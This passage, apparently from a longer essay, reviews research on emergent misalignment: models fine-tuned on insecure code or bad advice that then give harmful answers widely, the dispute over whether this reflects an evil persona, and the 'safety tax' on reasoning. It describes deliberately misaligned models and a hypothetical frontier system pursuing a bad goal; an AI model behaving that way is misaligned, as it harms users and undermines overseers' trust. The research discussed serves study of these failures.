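Self-ratings are weak evidence of insight, because a model that has learned to say alarming things might call itself evil for the same reason that it insults people. But the ratings roughly matched the amount of harm, and a model that couldn't tell good conduct from bad could hardly have produced them. Railton's prediction concerns systems that can't respond to ethically relevant features. These models seem to recognise such features and behave badly anyway, so they may not be a fair test of the prediction.

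The models' self-ratings matched their measured harmfulness less well after the researchers retrained them on correct answers to the same trivia questions. Measured harmfulness fell only to 0.43 on average, but the self-ratings fell to 0.14. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models, which still gave harmful answers but rated themselves as nearly harmless. The simpler explanation for this gap in a model is that retraining changed its descriptions of itself more than its other answers, though in a person we might suspect self-deception.

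Pate, He and colleagues (2026) also tested motivated reasoning directly. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* repeated four studies of political opinion with ten language models. The original studies had 8,558 human participants. In one, people read about an energy law, and those who were told they would later have to justify their party loyalties became more likely to agree with their party's position. None of the models reliably reproduced the human pattern when given the same instructions. Some models declined to give an opinion so often that the researchers couldn't compare them properly.

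These were ordinary models, not misaligned ones, and a model could still be biased in a way that doesn't resemble human bias. Pate and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models given a persona, such as a political affiliation, showed something like motivated reasoning. So we shouldn't expect a misaligned model to make excuses for itself the way people do, unless it misbehaves by playing a human character.

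### The dispute over bad personas

Some researchers think that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters from its training text, and that companies then train it to play a helpful assistant. On their account, fine-tuning the model on insecure code makes it more likely to play a malicious character, because such a character would write insecure code without warning anyone. This would explain why the misconduct spreads well beyond code. It would also give us a reason to expect poor reasoning from the model if malicious characters tend to reason poorly.

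The best support for this account comes from training models to behave well instead of badly. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to be helpful but had no safety training. They fine-tuned versions of it on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 good responses to a single kind of bad request, which was harassment for some versions and illegal acts for others. They removed examples that overlapped with certain other categories, such as weapons examples from the harassment set, to test whether good conduct would spread to those categories. It spread to them, and the models also became safer in general.

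The good responses followed one of four written codes of ethics, including a Kantian code, a code based on consequences, and a code modelled on Aristotle's virtues. The models also tended to pick up the matching outlook. For example, after narrow training on the code based on consequences, a model agreed more with statements that judge acts by their results than with statements about strict duties. Del Pinal and colleagues take this as evidence that narrow training brings out a whole character. But the experiment tested the models' conduct and opinions, so it doesn't show whether a better character also makes a model better at maths.

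Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against the persona account. A model represents each prompt internally as a long list of numbers, and prompts it treats as similar have similar lists. Before any bad training, the researchers measured how far each test question's list was from the average list for the training examples. The closer a question was to that average, the worse the model's answer tended to be after training, with an average correlation between distance and bad answers of −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and training set. They reason that a model with a general evil persona should behave badly whether or not a question resembles its training examples.

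Models that the researchers instructed to be evil didn't show this pattern consistently. Their average correlation was −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned versions of the same models on the same questions. Rewriting bad advice in the examples as computer code, or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average, although the content stayed the same.

These results count against a complete change of character, but they are less decisive than the averages suggest. The instructed models ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and one of them, Olmo, showed almost exactly the same pattern as its fine-tuned version. The −0.73 is also an average over groups of up to 20 questions, using the part of each model where the link was strongest, so predicting the answer to a single question would be much harder. Character can also show more strongly in some settings than in others. For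 example, a man who cheats at cards may be more tempted to cheat at dominoes than on his tax return.

The dispute affects where we should expect mistakes. If Li and colleagues are right, a misaligned model might give terrible advice about health and still give good advice about engineering. The maths models in EMERGE fit this pattern, since they did much worse at maths and about as well as before on everything else.

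If the persona account is right, a model's behaviour depends on which persona it adopts. Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, told very small models to answer exam questions as various kinds of student. The model they studied most closely gave the correct answer a lower probability with unflattering descriptions, such as "bad student", than with flattering ones, but the difference was only 0.0027, or about a quarter of a percentage point. "Bad student" describes someone who does poorly in exams, so this result is no evidence about wicked characters, who may do well in them.

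### When training for good conduct lowers scores

Researchers have often found that training a language model to behave better makes its reasoning worse. This is evidence against the idea that good conduct and good reasoning go together in these models. In *Safety Tax* (2025), two models specially trained in step-by-step reasoning lost 15.2 and 14.6 points of accuracy on reasoning tests after learning from a set of examples to refuse harmful requests directly. A second set of safety examples reduced accuracy less but was also less effective at making the models safe.

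That loss is much larger than the average for bad training in EMERGE, though the models and tests were different. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that such losses come from the style of the safety examples, so it would be a mistake to conclude that virtue makes models worse at reasoning. The examples usually come from another model or from human writers, so they don't read like the model's own text. The further they were from the model's own style, the more its reasoning suffered. Rewriting them in that style improved reasoning accuracy by 30.2 per cent with one set of examples and 21.2 per cent with another, compared with ordinary training on the originals, and the models stayed just as safe.

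The same explanation might account for some of the gap between the misaligned models and the controls in EMERGE. A well-behaved model would seldom give wrong legal advice unprompted, so such advice is probably further from its usual style than correct advice is. If so, the misaligned models might have lost the extra point and a half of capability because the examples were unfamiliar, not because they were bad. Researchers could test this by comparing bad examples in the model's own style with good examples in an unfamiliar style.

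Engineers may also be able to avoid the loss altogether. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains models on safety and reasoning together. At each training step, it calculates which change to the model would make it safer and which would make it reason better. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the safety change that works against reasoning. For example, if the safety change would move the model three units east and two units south, and reasoning improves to the north, the method keeps only the three units east. This is guaranteed not to harm reasoning only when the changes are small, but the researchers report that it made models of between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters safer without reducing their general reasoning ability.

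A model's behavior and its reasoning ability can change separately. Depending on the method, training for good conduct can lower reasoning scores a lot or not at all, and training on bad examples can lower them, leave them unchanged or raise them slightly.

### From altered models to systems with goals

In all these experiments, researchers deliberately made a model behave badly by fine-tuning it on a few hundred or a few thousand examples. This is very different from how a frontier system, one of the most advanced models of its time, might acquire a bad goal while being trained on long and difficult tasks. Such a system would develop its skills and its goal together, and the skills might serve the goal well. If a fine-tuned model does worse on a test, the reason may be that the late fine-tuning disrupted abilities it already had.

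It is also unclear whether the altered models have goals. They give harmful answers to separate questions, which isn't the same as working towards something for months, as the swindler did. The capability tests were short too. A model can get a science question right and still be unable to finish a project, so the scores are weak evidence of whether misaligned systems would keep changing their aims, as Carl did with his frauds. The EMERGE researchers trained each combination of model and examples only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much a second run can differ from the first.

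Comparing the models that companies release wouldn't solve the problem, because developers work on capability and conduct at the same time. The two newest models in EMERGE, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were also the two that bad training changed least. For Qwen3.8-27B, this may partly be because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. But even if every new model were both more capable and better behaved than the last, that could simply be because companies had spent money on improving both, and it wouldn't show that good conduct makes a model more capable.

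A better test would change only the goals of one frontier model, then give the original and the altered version the same project for several weeks. If the altered version finished less of it, the researchers would still have to find out whether it had become less capable or had spent time on something else.
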